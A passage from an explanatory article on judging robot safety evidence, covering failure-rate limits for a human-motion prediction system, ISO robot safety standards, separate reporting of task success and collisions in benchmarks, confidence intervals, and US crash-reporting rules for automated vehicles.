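Here ρ₁ is the correlation between failures in neighbouring windows, ρ₂ the correlation between failures in windows two steps apart, and so on. The extra factor of 2 is needed because every movement appears twice in the data. The recordings have 50 frames a second, the system uses 25, and the data includes the odd and even frames as separate sequences.

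They then calculated a Clopper-Pearson upper limit from the reduced numbers. They don't report the number of windows or the effective sample size, but a hypothetical example shows how much the correction can matter. With 100,000 windows and *L* = 10, the effective sample size would be 5,000, the 436 failures would count as about 22, and the upper limit on P(F) would be about 1.0%. Treating all the windows as independent would give 0.54%.

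### How often a failed prediction leads to contact

The researchers estimated P(D | F) from the 265 billion simulated replays that produced 4 dangerous failures. They chose the person's position and orientation at random and started each replay at a random point in a recorded pick-and-place movement.

Simulating only the failures greatly reduced the computing needed. If 1.3% of predictions fail, an hour of operation contains 11,700 failed checks, so 265 billion replays correspond to about 23 million hours.

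Each of the two upper limits has 99.9995% confidence. Since the researchers drew the placements independently of the recorded motions, both limits hold together with 99.999% confidence, and their product is an upper limit on P(D).

### The results and a recalculation

Thumm and colleagues compared their main method with three alternatives. One follows the standard ISO 13855 and assumes any part of the body could move at 2 metres a second in any direction. Another uses a single conformal threshold for the whole prediction instead of a separate threshold for each joint and moment. The third skips conformal calibration and assumes the errors follow a bell curve. They also tested the main method with and without inputs that a monitor had flagged as unlike the training data.

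| Method | Joint positions missed | Median volume of regions (m³) | P(F) | Dangerous failures in 265 billion replays | Upper limit on PFH_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13855 speed | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.686 | 0.287% | 0 | 1.62 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Single threshold | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.413 | 0.0462% | 0 | 1.91 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Main method, all inputs | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.090 | 1.30% | 4 | 9.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Main method, flagged inputs removed | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.090 | 1.30% | 4 | 9.50 × 10⁻⁷ |
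| No conformal calibration | 6.8 × 10⁻³ | 0.011 | 18.0% | 24,722 | 1.61 × 10⁻² |

The main method's regions are 7.6 times smaller than those based on ISO 13855, which leaves the robot more room to work. Its limit on dangerous failures is higher, but still within level d. The single threshold gives a limit about 50 times lower than the main method's, but the largest 5% of its regions exceed 6.35 cubic metres, compared with 0.65 for the main method.

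The main method aimed for 99.99% coverage of each joint position, which allows a miss rate of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, but the measured rate was 1.6 times that. The calibration and test data came from different people, who may move differently, so the exchangeability condition may not hold. But the researchers based the hourly limit on failures counted in the test data, so it doesn't depend on the coverage target.

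The good coverage did not come from unusually accurate predictions either. For the pose 80 milliseconds ahead, the average error was 22.0 millimetres, compared with 23.8 for repeating the last pose.

Calibration reduced the limit on P(F) by a factor of 14, but dangerous failures in the replays fell by a factor of about 6,200. Larger regions keep the robot further away, so a joint can be slightly outside its region and still be well clear of the arm.

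A reader can recalculate most of the hourly limits from the table. With no dangerous failures, the 99.9995% limit on P(D | F) is 12.2/*N*, where *N* is the number of replays. The numerator is larger than the 3 in the rule of three because that rule uses 95% confidence. With four dangerous failures, the limit is 21.5/*N*. Multiplying the limit on P(D | F) by 900,000 and by the value in the P(F) column gives the following hourly limits.

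| Method | Limit on P(D \| F) | Recalculated limit on PFH_D | Reported limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 4.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.91 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Main method, flagged inputs removed | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.50 × 10⁻⁷ |
| ISO 13855 speed | 4.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.62 × 10⁻⁷ |
| No conformal calibration | 9.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.55 × 10⁻² | 1.61 × 10⁻² |

The single-threshold and main-method rows agree. The uncalibrated row is about 4% off, and the ISO 13855 row differs by more than a third, which is too much to be explained by rounding. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it doesn't change the conclusion, because both ISO 13855 figures fall within level d.

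The P(F) values aren't labeled as upper limits in the table, but the calculation works only if they are. The miss rates support this reading. Each prediction contains 130 joint positions (13 joints at 10 moments), so the share of predictions with a miss can be at most 130 times the miss rate per position. For the ISO 13855 method, that maximum is 0.065%. The P(F) in the table is 0.287%, which is too high to be the observed share if both figures come from the same predictions.

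The main result only just reaches level d. A fifth dangerous failure in the replays would have raised the limit to about 1.03 × 10⁻⁶. The best estimate is lower, since using the observed share of 4 in 265 billion instead of its upper limit gives 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, even with the upper limit on P(F). More replays would probably bring the limit closer to this estimate, but the researchers should fix the number of replays in advance, for the same reason as with ordinary trials.

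### Where the person stands

The hourly limit depends heavily on where the simulated person stood. Thumm and colleagues placed the person anywhere within 10 metres of the robot, so the person was in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes per hour of operation, or about 4% of the time. Per hour that the person spends in the robot's path, the same limit is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures, which would be in the range of level a.

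If staff were in the storeroom arm's path for 23 minutes an hour instead of 2.3, a limit of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ would become about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is in level b. The developers could also lower the figure without improving the robot. If they spread the placements evenly over a circle of twice the radius, they would expect one dangerous failure instead of four, and with one failure the limit would be about 6.6 × 10⁻⁷. A report that uses this method should therefore state the radius and the time staff spend in the robot's path next to the result.

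ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023) uses PFH to describe the failure of a safety function, whereas Thumm and colleagues count a failure only if the robot touches somebody. Their figure is therefore lower when people are rarely near the robot. But designers who follow the standard's guidance already consider how often people are exposed to a hazard when they choose the required performance level. If they then use a PFH_D that also includes exposure, they count the same low exposure twice.

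### The people and movements in the test

All the test motions came from one person, so the 99.999% confidence doesn't account for how much other people's movements vary. Correcting for overlapping windows doesn't fix this, because it adjusts only for repetition within that person's recordings.

The number of replays doesn't solve this problem either. The researchers replayed each of the 436 failed predictions about 600 million times on average. This gives a precise answer for those 436, but somebody who stumbles or uses a crutch might cause a kind of failure that isn't among them. The limit on P(D | F) is calculated as if the replayed failures represented all future ones.

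The researchers also removed all test data in which a body part moved faster than 2 metres a second, for every method in the table, because the ISO 13855 method assumes that this never happens. The hourly limit therefore excludes the fastest movements, such as a hand thrown out during a fall, which could be among the hardest to predict.

The monitor for unusual inputs removed only 2 of the 436 failures in this test, although the researchers had set it to flag about 10% of inputs. If it flagged a similar share of the test data, choosing the same number of inputs at random would have removed about 44 failures. The researchers suggest that the monitor could matter more in other settings.

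When an image is flagged during continuous operation, the system uses an earlier prediction instead. Compared with requiring 50 valid images in a row, this reduced the share of unusable pose histories from 16.6% to 12.6% and increased the average prediction error by 1.9%. The researchers calibrated the regions only on fresh predictions, so the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to reused ones.

The calculation leaves out some dangers. The system assumes that exactly one person is present throughout, so the result doesn't cover a second person who walks in. The system also takes a median of 66 milliseconds to produce a prediction on a powerful PC, although a new camera frame arrives every 40 milliseconds. Thumm and colleagues leave timing guarantees and the handling of people who enter or exit to future work.

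### What the current standards require

Thumm and colleagues call their PFH_D limit "necessary but not sufficient" for level d, because ISO 13849-1 also has requirements for the structure of the control system, the detection of faults, and protection against faults that disable several parts at once. Designers also need measures against systematic failures, which come from mistakes in the design or software. One example is a network that always misjudges a certain posture. DGUV notes that the software section of the 2023 edition has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence, so it doesn't cover how to rule out such a fault in a neural network.

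The level d target comes from ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots. The study cites a 2021 edition of the standard's first part, but the relevant editions are from 2011 and 2025. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) explains that the 2011 edition required level d with a Category 3 structure, or an equivalent under a related grading system. In Category 3, a single fault must not disable the safety function, which usually means two channels back each other up. The vision system has a single channel and no spare hardware, so it can't meet this requirement on its own.

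Since the 2025 edition, a robot can also reach level d without Category 3 if its PFH is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷. This allows Category 2, which has one working channel and regular tests to detect faults. In ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, a member of the standards committee recalls that the figure took years of debate. He welcomes the change partly because he considers systematic failures a greater concern than random hardware faults in complex technology, and a second identical channel does little to prevent systematic failures.

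The main method's limit of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ is more than twice the new threshold, so the vision system meets neither condition. The single-threshold version has a low enough figure, but it would still need the tests and other measures the standard requires.

The hourly limit covers only errors in predicting the person's movements. Hardware problems such as a broken camera, a computer fault or a worn brake would add to the total. Designers normally add up the PFH values of all the parts that perform a safety function. If prediction errors use 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ of the 10⁻⁶ allowed at level d, only 5 × 10⁻⁸ is left for everything else.

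Not every robot or function has to meet level d. Ferraro and colleagues describe a new class of robots that need only level b. Their moving parts weigh at most 10 kilograms, move at up to 250 millimetres a second and can press with a force of up to 50 newtons. For complete robot installations, the second part of the standard gives a default level for each safety function. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the default is level d for a protective stop and level c for an emergency stop, and designers can choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment.

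The contents list of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) marks the annex with these levels as normative, meaning binding, although IBF Solutions calls it informative. The normative marking matches KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, in which a robot safety specialist explains that the final drafts require designers of an installation to use either the listed levels or a risk assessment with parameters set in the annex. Since 7 September 2026, robots that comply with the new edition have been presumed to meet the matching requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive.

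The ISO standard excludes the hazards that arise when a robot arm rides on a mobile platform, so the developers of the storeroom arm would have to assess its driving separately.

### The hardware test

The test on a real robot doesn't confirm the hourly limit. Thumm and colleagues calculated the limit with poses from two ordinary cameras, whose images they combined to work out depth, but on the real robot they used a camera that measures depth directly. That camera's errors may differ, and the paper gives no coverage figure for it.

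The paper also omits the number of hardware tests. Even if the robot had stopped in time in 1,000 independent tests, the rule of three would still allow a failure in 0.3% of approaches. If people approached the robot ten times an hour, that would allow 0.03 contacts an hour, which is 30,000 times the upper limit of level d. Running 1,000 tests could reveal a serious fault in the installation, such as a badly aligned camera, but could not measure a failure rate near one in a million hours.

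## Separating task completion from safe behaviour

A trial has two results that matter to a buyer: whether the robot reached its goal, and whether a safety failure occurred. A report can count the four possible combinations in a two-by-two table.

| | No safety failure | Safety failure |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | *a* (clean success) | *b* |
| Goal not reached | *c* | *d* |

A report with only a completion rate and a collision rate gives the totals of the top row and the right-hand column, but very different tables can have the same totals. Suppose two versions of the storeroom arm each run 1,000 trials, and collisions are the only safety failures.

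| | Calculation | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered, no collision | *a* | 800 | 600 |
| Delivered, collision | *b* | 0 | 200 |
| Not delivered, no collision | *c* | 0 | 200 |
| Not delivered, collision | *d* | 200 | 0 |
| Task completion rate | (*a* + *b*)/*n* | 80% | 80% |
| Collision rate | (*b* + *d*)/*n* | 20% | 20% |
| Clean success rate | *a*/*n* | 80% | 60% |
| Share of successes with contact | *b*/(*a* + *b*) | 0% | 25% |

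Arm A collides only in trials it fails to finish, while Arm B collides only in trials that end in a successful delivery. In general, if the completion rate is *S* and the collision rate is *F*, the clean success rate can be anywhere from *S* − *F* (or zero, if that is negative) up to the smaller of *S* and 1 − *F*. If the report also gives the number of clean successes, a reader can work out all four combinations of completion and collision. The clean success rate doesn't replace the collision rate, because staff near either arm would see the same number of collisions even though Arm A has more clean successes.

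Some studies report unsafe successes as a share of all trials rather than of successes, and the two shares can differ a lot. Fan and colleagues found that 10.8% of trials with the policy OpenVLA-7B were unsafe successes, the lowest share among 18 policies on one benchmark. But 22.6% of its trials were unsafe, and the 10.8% figure excludes more than half of these because the policy also failed the task.

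Unsafe failures also deserve attention because safety violations can be more frequent when a robot fails its task. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, measures violations per opportunity, where an opportunity is any occasion on which a safety rule applies. For every policy it tested, this rate was about 1.7 to 7 times higher in failed trials than in successful ones. Because the rate accounts for the number of opportunities, the difference can't be explained by failed trials simply having more of them.

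The clean success rate also depends on when the evaluation ends. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the simulation running for five seconds after the robot reaches its goal. An orange dropped from too high may land on the plate, which registers as a success, and then roll off.

### Contact during successful navigation

Pham and colleagues built a benchmark called VLN-SAFE to count contact separately in successful and failed trials. They ran six published navigation programs, without retraining them, on 1,839 routes through simulated buildings. A program succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the goal, and fails if it hasn't stopped after 500 actions. They ran every route twice, once letting the robot slide along walls, as is usual, and once with the walls blocking it.

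| Program | Completion, sliding | Successes with contact, sliding | Clean success, sliding | Completion, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 56.8% | 29.2% | 31.4% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 41.7% | 37.7% | 50.5% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 40.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 38.5% | 34.4% | 27.7% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 40.9% | 17.8% | 12.1% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 41.5% | 12.9% | 10.4% |

OmniNav has the highest completion rate but only the fourth-highest clean success rate. On a second set of 1,223 longer routes, 79.1% of ETP-R1's successes included contact.

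Across the six programs, the first contact in a successful trial typically came 32–46% of the way through, so these contacts weren't just brushes against furniture at the destination. When ETP-R1 succeeded with contact, it made contact on an average of 5.0 steps. Most collision steps still occurred in failed trials, so a total collision count mainly describes the failures.

Blocking the robot at walls, rather than letting it slide along them, turned between 44% and 91% of the successes with contact into failures, compared with 11–42% of those without contact. This can make the share of successes that involve contact misleading. StreamVLN's share fell from 38.5% to 17.6% when sliding was off, even though its collisions rose from 6.8% to 41.4% of steps, because many of the trials with contact no longer counted as successes. Of the papers with standard results that Pham and colleagues surveyed,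 only three state whether sliding was on.

The collision detection method matters just as much. The cruder rule, which counts a collision when the robot fails to move, missed 77.7–87.6% of the trials with contact because a robot sliding along a wall is still moving.

Pham and colleagues' own flag doesn't measure force or damage, and it misses some contact. It never triggers when the robot turns on the spot, or for contact with moving people or with objects missing from the simulator's map.

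The researchers also added a guard that stops the robot from driving forward when a collision looks likely. One part records where the robot got stuck, and the other checks a depth camera. They tested each part separately on ETP-R1 with sliding turned off.

| Version | Completion | Clean success |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 50.5% | 29.1% |
| Memory only | 57.6% | 29.1% |
| Depth camera only | 52.9% | 39.2% |
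| Both | 57.4% | 39.2% |

The memory raised completion, but all the extra clean successes came from the camera. With sliding on, the full guard raised ETP-R1's clean success rate from 37.7% to 50.1% and left its completion rate almost unchanged, so a report that gave only completion would not have shown the improvement.

A collision rate also needs a stated unit. In this section it means the share of trials with at least one collision, but the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) defines it as collision events per time step. The choice of unit can reverse a result. With sliding off, the guard cut OmniNav's collision steps from 18.7 to 7.1 per trial, but its collision events, which are unbroken runs of those steps, rose from 3.36 to 6.27. Events rose because the guard broke long presses against a wall into several short contacts.

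### Reaching the goal through an obstacle

The simulated arm in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* can pass through the pillars in its way. The study compares two kinds of policy, neither of which can sense the pillars. During training, the ordinary policy receives a penalty only for contact, while the cautious one also receives a penalty for coming within 8 centimetres of a pillar. The study trained both with pillars of 3-centimetre radius, then tested them with thicker ones.

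| Pillar radius | Clean success, ordinary policy | Clean success, cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 cm (as in training) | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| 3.5 cm | 69.3% | 94.3% |
| 4.0 cm | 32.9% | 94.3% |
| 5.5 cm | 9.5% | 89.4% |

The ordinary policy learned to pass the pillars with an average clearance of less than a centimetre, while the cautious one kept nearly 5 centimetres away. Neither policy can sense the pillars, so their size doesn't affect either policy's path or completion rate. At the end of training, the ordinary policy reached the goal in 99.0% of trials and the cautious one in 93.5%. A buyer who compared only completion rates would choose the ordinary policy, which hits the thickest pillars in about 90% of trials.

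The arm could pass through pillars by design. In early runs where a collision ended the trial, the ordinary policy ended up colliding every time during training, which would have made the comparison useless. If a collision ends the trial, an unsafe success is impossible and the completion rate equals the clean success rate. Readers therefore need to know whether trials continued after a collision.

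### Intervals for completion rates

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, note that tests of robot arms on real hardware often have only 10 to 60 trials. The textbook interval, which fails when no trials fail, also fails when all of them succeed. The Wilson interval works better for small samples. For an observed share *p̂* of *n* trials, it is

(p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

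where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval contains every true rate that lies within *z* standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from the true rate instead of the observed one.

| Trials | Half succeed | 90% succeed | All succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24–76% | 60–98% | 72–100% |
| 20 | 30–70% | 70–97% | 84–100% |
| 50 | 37–63% | 79–96% | 93–100% |
| 100 | 40–60% | 83–94% | 96–100% |

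The storeroom arm's 870 deliveries in 1,000 trials give a Wilson interval of 84.8% to 88.9%. The same formula works for clean success and for the share of successes with contact, but the denominator for that share is the number of successes. If a robot succeeds in 10 of 50 trials and makes contact in 5 of those successes, the interval for the share is 24% to 76%. Wilson intervals assume independent trials, so repeated scenes make them too narrow. For a safety ceiling, the exact one-sided limit is better because the Wilson interval doesn't guarantee its stated confidence at very low rates.

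When developers compare two policies, they can save trials by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough, provided the test allows for this. Snyder and colleagues run the policies in pairs and keep a running score that starts at 1. After each pair, they multiply the score by

1 + ξ(new policy's result − old policy's result)

where results range from 0 to 1, and ξ is a number from 0 to 1 that they choose using earlier pairs only. They declare the new policy better once the score reaches 20, which keeps the chance of a false claim to at most 5%, however often they look. With ξ fixed at 0.5, a new policy that succeeded every time while the old one failed would reach 20 after 8 pairs.

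### A safety shield on a real robot

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, tested a wheeled robot with and without a shield, a program that replaces a proposed movement if the robot's laser scanner indicates that it would be unsafe. The robot had to drive to marked areas in a room of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres, and it reached the right area in 61.1% of trials both with and without the shield. It collided in 27.8% of trials without the shield and in none with it.

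Corsi and colleagues give the number of trials only for the shielded robot, which had 18. The percentages for the unshielded robot match 11 successes and 5 collisions in 18 trials. The smallest number of trials that gives both percentages is 18 and the next is 36, so the unshielded robot most likely had 18 trials too.

| | Shield on | Shield off |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 11 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
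| 95% Wilson interval for completion | 39–80% | 39–80% |
| Collisions | 0 of 18 | 5 of 18 |
| 95% Wilson interval for collisions | 0–18% | 13–51% |

The one-sided 95% upper limit on the shielded robot's collision rate is 15.3%, so the test can't show that collisions are rare. It can address a different question, whether the shield made a difference. If it made none, the 5 collisions could equally well have fallen on any 5 of the 36 trials. The chance that all 5 would fall on the 18 unshielded ones is

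C(18, 5) / C(36, 5) = 8,568 / 376,992 = 2.3%

Fisher's exact test doubles this to include the equally extreme result in the other direction, which gives a *p*-value of 0.045. This is moderate evidence that the shield prevents collisions, but with 4 unshielded collisions instead of 5, the *p*-value would be 0.10. If the researchers used the same starting positions in both conditions, a paired test would be more suitable, and its *p*-value would be at least 0.06.

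Completion rates were equal in the hardware test, but with 18 trials in each condition, the true rates could differ by about 29 percentage points in either direction. In simulation, the shield reduced completion by 1.8 to 11.9 points in the three navigation tests, and the hardware test is too small to rule out a loss of that size.

In the simulated trials, a collision ended the run. If this was also true on the hardware, the unshielded robot had 11 successes, 5 collisions and 2 other failures, while the shielded robot had 11 successes, no collisions and 7 other failures. The shield would then have prevented collisions without increasing the number of completed tasks.

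### Avoiding collisions by not moving

A robot can also avoid every collision while hardly doing its job. In *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Lei, Bi and colleagues (2026) simulated two four-legged robots carrying an object through a narrow gate. They ran 30 trials with each of five training methods and counted only collision-free arrivals.

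| Method | Collisions | Clean arrivals | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| HAPPO | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| UCA | 2 | 16 | 12 |
| MACPO | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Lei and colleagues' method | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Two methods had no collisions, and both have the same upper limit on the collision rate, 9.5%. But the pair of robots using one method reached the goal every time, while the pair using the other reached it only twice. Lei and colleagues explain that when the safety penalty is heavy or the environment is difficult, robots may wander in front of an obstacle instead of approaching the goal.

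Developers can cause the opposite problem by penalising delay too heavily. *TASC* (2026) describes a service robot that rarely ran out of time in a simulated crowd of ten pedestrians but had a collision rate of 17.4%. The paper identifies the training reward as a likely cause of both results, because the reward penalised a timeout as heavily as a collision. Waiting also helped little in the simulator, where pedestrians walked into a stopped robot. *TASC* argues that a temporary stop is the safer failure among real people.

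Test conditions can also hide a policy's failure to move. *TASC* retrained eight policies, and six of them stood still when there were no pedestrians, although all eight drove normally when there was at least one. In an empty corridor, those six would have had no collisions but would never have reached their goal.

### Timeouts

A timeout counts as a failure to complete the task and stays in the denominator of the completion rate. If the storeroom arm's 130 undelivered orders were all timeouts and the developers left them out, its completion rate would rise from 87% to 100%. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* likewise calculates its success rates over all 625 planned tasks, counting runs in which faulty code never moves the robot as failures.

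Trials in which the robot doesn't move also lower the collision rate, as happened with the inactive policies in Peng and colleagues' tests. A report should therefore give the rate both for all trials and for only those in which the robot moved.

A longer time limit gives a slow robot more chance to finish and more chance to hit something. Some robots also have other limits. With sliding off, ETP-R1 reached the 500-action limit in only 0.1% of trials, but it used up its separate allowance of 15 navigation decisions in 38.4%. A report that listed only the 500-action timeouts would miss nearly all the trials in which the robot reached a limit.

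Knowing why the robot stopped also helps. *SEAR* (2026), which tests robot programs written by AI models, traces each failed or partly successful evaluation to what stopped the robot. The cause could be physical impossibility, a rule the AI model had written for itself, or a block by the surrounding system, such as its safety guard, motion planner or step limit. For the storeroom arm, frequent stops by the safety guard would suggest that its policy often proposes unsafe movements, even if none led to a collision.

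A timeout without a collision isn't necessarily safe. A robot arm could stop with a heavy box above somebody's head, or block the aisle during an emergency. Developers should record where the robot stopped and what it was holding, and count a dangerous stop as a safety failure.

### Human help

On real hardware, a supervisor often steps in before a trial ends. Suppose the developers run 100 deliveries with the real storeroom arm, and a supervisor can guide the arm or press a stop button.

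| Outcome | Trials |
|---|---|
| Delivered without help or collision | 70 |
| Delivered after the supervisor guided the arm | 12 |
| Supervisor stopped the arm to prevent a collision | 5 |
| Collision, not delivered | 3 |
| Timeout | 10 |

The arm's completion rate is 70% on its own and 82% with help. Leaving out the 17 trials with an intervention would give 70 out of 83, or 84%, which is higher than either. The observed collision rate is 3%, but it would have been 8% without the five emergency stops if each one prevented a collision. A report can give 3% and 8% as a range, because nobody knows what the arm would have done without the stops. The developers should decide before the test when the supervisor may step in, since a nervous supervisor will stop the arm more often than a relaxed one, which will lower the number of collisions.

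Researchers often measure help as a share of time. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines the intervention rate as the share of steps with an active intervention, averaged over trials, and recommends reporting it with the success rate under intervention. *UniIntervene++* (2026), which studies robots that learn with human corrections, reports success separately from the human intervention rate, based on the steps a person controls. A share of steps may not show how many trials needed help. If a person controls 1% of every trial in a set of 100 equally long trials, the rate is 1% and no delivery was fully autonomous. The rate is also 1% if the person controls the whole of one trial, but the other 99 deliveries could have been fully autonomous.

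Automatic interventions differ from a supervisor's if the product will include the same mechanism. Corsi and colleagues' shield intervened in 7.8% of steps on the real robot, but a robot sold with the shield would also use it, so the results with the shield on are the relevant ones. Results with a supervisor apply to the product only if the buyer will also provide one.

### When one score is enough

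The clean success rate is itself a combined score, covering both task completion and collisions, and it is most useful when it is high. A collision rules out a clean success, so a robot with 99% clean successes has collided in at most 1% of trials. A high clean success rate is therefore a reasonable pass mark for a buyer who would reject a robot for either failing the task or colliding, as in the acceptance test by GS and colleagues.

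A low clean success rate can result from collisions or from timeouts. In the test by Lei and colleagues, HAPPO had a clean success rate of 17% and MACPO had 7%, although HAPPO collided in 25 of 30 trials and MACPO in none. HAPPO scores higher because a timeout and a collision count equally as failures. If a collision is *w* times as bad as a timeout, HAPPO's total penalty is 25*w* and MACPO's is 28. MACPO is then better for any *w* above 1.12, and most buyers would surely set *w* higher than that.

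A combined score can hide unsafe behaviour even when its weights are explicit. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes a safety score that is a weighted sum of scores for perception, planning and execution. With equal weights, a robot that scores 1, 1 and 0.4 gets the same average as one that scores 0.8 on all three, although the first is much less safe when it moves.

Severity scores have a similar weakness. Fan and colleagues score each trial by its worst violation, from 0 at the safety threshold to 1 at a level they consider severe, and average the scores over all trials. With a threshold of 200 newtons and a severe level of 400, a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 500 scores 1. The score distinguishes a slight excess from a violent impact, which a count of violations can't do. But a policy with severe violations in 10% of trials gets the same average as one with violations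 half as severe in 20%, so Fan and colleagues report the score alongside the completion and safety rates.

Partial credit for progress is easier to justify, because every part of the score measures the same thing. Snyder and colleagues found that partial credit could halve the number of trials needed to distinguish two policies, compared with counting only full successes. But a partial-credit score still measures only progress. *RoboLab*, for example, gives every successful trial a score of 1, even if the robot picked up the wrong object or dropped something on the way, and records those errors separately.

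A weighted score is defensible when the costs of all outcomes are in the same unit and the developers set the weights before the test. If nobody were in the storeroom, an undelivered order might cost 5 euros in staff time and a collision 50 euros in damage. Arms A and B would both cost 11 euros per order, because these costs depend only on the completion and collision rates. If damaged goods also had to be replaced after delivery, arm B would cost more, and the calculation would need all four cells of the table.

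Where people could be hurt, a score that lets extra deliveries make up for collisions is hard to defend. A buyer can instead set a maximum acceptable rate of dangerous failures, reject every robot whose upper limit for that rate is higher, and compare completion rates among the rest.

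## Reading counts of physical incidents

The storeroom arm ran for 40 hours, and its report lists no physical incidents. Suppose it bumped a nurse's elbow, and she rubbed the spot and carried on working. The developers could honestly report 0 or 1 incidents, depending on their definition. That definition needs to specify how much harm counts, who must report it and by when, and when the robot counts as in use. If a technician was guiding the arm by hand when it touched the nurse, the event might not belong in the arm's record.

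### The US crash-reporting order

Since 2021, the US road safety agency NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. The current rules, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and cover two kinds of system. An automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A Level 2 system steers and controls the speed while a human driver keeps watching the road.

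| Part of the rule | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| In use | Engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end | Same |
| Serious crash | Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, a towed vehicle, or a struck pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Same, except for towing |
| Deadline for a serious crash | Five days after the company has notice of it | Same |
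| Lesser crash | Damage above $1,000, or any damage if the vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved | No report needed |
| Deadline for a lesser crash | The 15th of the following month | None |

The 30-second window ensures that a crash still counts if the system hands control back just before impact. Failed attempts to switch the system on also count as use. A vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything if its braking or steering contributed, or allegedly contributed, to a collision between others.

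The order requires reports from the companies it names, currently 106, and not from drivers or owners. A company that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

Before the 2025 amendment, companies had to report every crash of a vehicle with an automated driving system. Now, if another car bumps a waiting robotaxi and does $600 of damage, with nobody hurt, the operator doesn't have to report it. A fall in reports after June 2025 therefore doesn't show that the vehicles were driving better. For Level 2 systems, the amendment removed the requirement to report crashes in which the only serious consequence was a towed vehicle. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticised that change and argued that the agency should have dealt with underreporting first.

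According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report. An empty month in the public files could now mean that a company had no crashes, did no driving, or failed to report.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026) announced that the agency was seeking approval to continue collecting crash reports for three more years. NHTSA had received 14 comments, many of them proposing changes, but it kept the reporting order in its current form and plans to make it a permanent regulation. It describes the order as an early-warning system for finding defects, which is not currently designed for comparing companies or technologies. NHTSA declined to require mileage, so the federal files list crashes but not how far the vehicles drove. A company with 50 reports may be safer than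 one with 5 if its vehicles drive a hundred times as far.

### Crashes the company doesn't hear about

The deadlines run from the moment a company has notice of a crash. The order defines notice broadly enough to include a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a newspaper article, and the company can't wait until it has verified the facts. But it doesn't have to report crashes it never hears about.

Consumer Reports (2026) calls this a significant weakness and gives two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, as examples. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it hadn't designed the programme to transmit crash information. It learned of a crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of one in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators got in touch. Consumer Reports wants manufacturers that are technically able to monitor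 their vehicles to be required to find and report crashes.

NHTSA correctly replied that notice already includes information from any source and in any form. That doesn't answer the criticism, because a broad definition doesn't help when a company receives no information about a crash. The agency added that it checks police reports, news and consumer complaints for crashes that companies should have reported.

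The problem also distorts comparisons between manufacturers. Suppose two manufacturers each have 100 crashes in which an airbag deploys with Level 2 engaged. The first company's cars transmit every airbag deployment, while the second company relies on customer reports and learns of only 30. The first would appear more than three times as dangerous because it has better records. NHTSA warns readers of this effect on the web page where it publishes the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The effect matters less for robotaxis because their operators own and closely monitor the vehicles.

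Even when a crash is reported, the public may not see all the details. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was within its intended operating conditions, and the written description of the crash. Without the description, a reader often can't tell whether the vehicle hit something or was hit. Consumer Reports argues that crash details should rarely be confidential.

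Suppose a hospital robot's arm bumps a nurse's elbow. If she tells nobody and the arm has no contact sensor, the developers will record zero incidents in good faith. They should explain in their report how they would have learned of an incident.

### Three zeros in Waymo's data

The robotaxi company Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so readers can calculate rates. Its safety data through March 2026 cover 220.6 million miles without a human driver. In three of its five areas, Waymo reports no crashes with a serious injury or death, which it lists as a −100% difference from human drivers. One of those areas, Atlanta, was included for the first time in that release (Waymo, 2026).

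The human benchmark estimates how often human drivers would have such crashes in the same places. Multiplying it by the mileage gives *E*, the number of crashes expected at the human rate. Under the Poisson model used earlier for the arm's 40 hours, the chance of seeing no crashes at that rate is e^(−*E*). If there were none, the upper limit on the crash rate is about 3 divided by the mileage.

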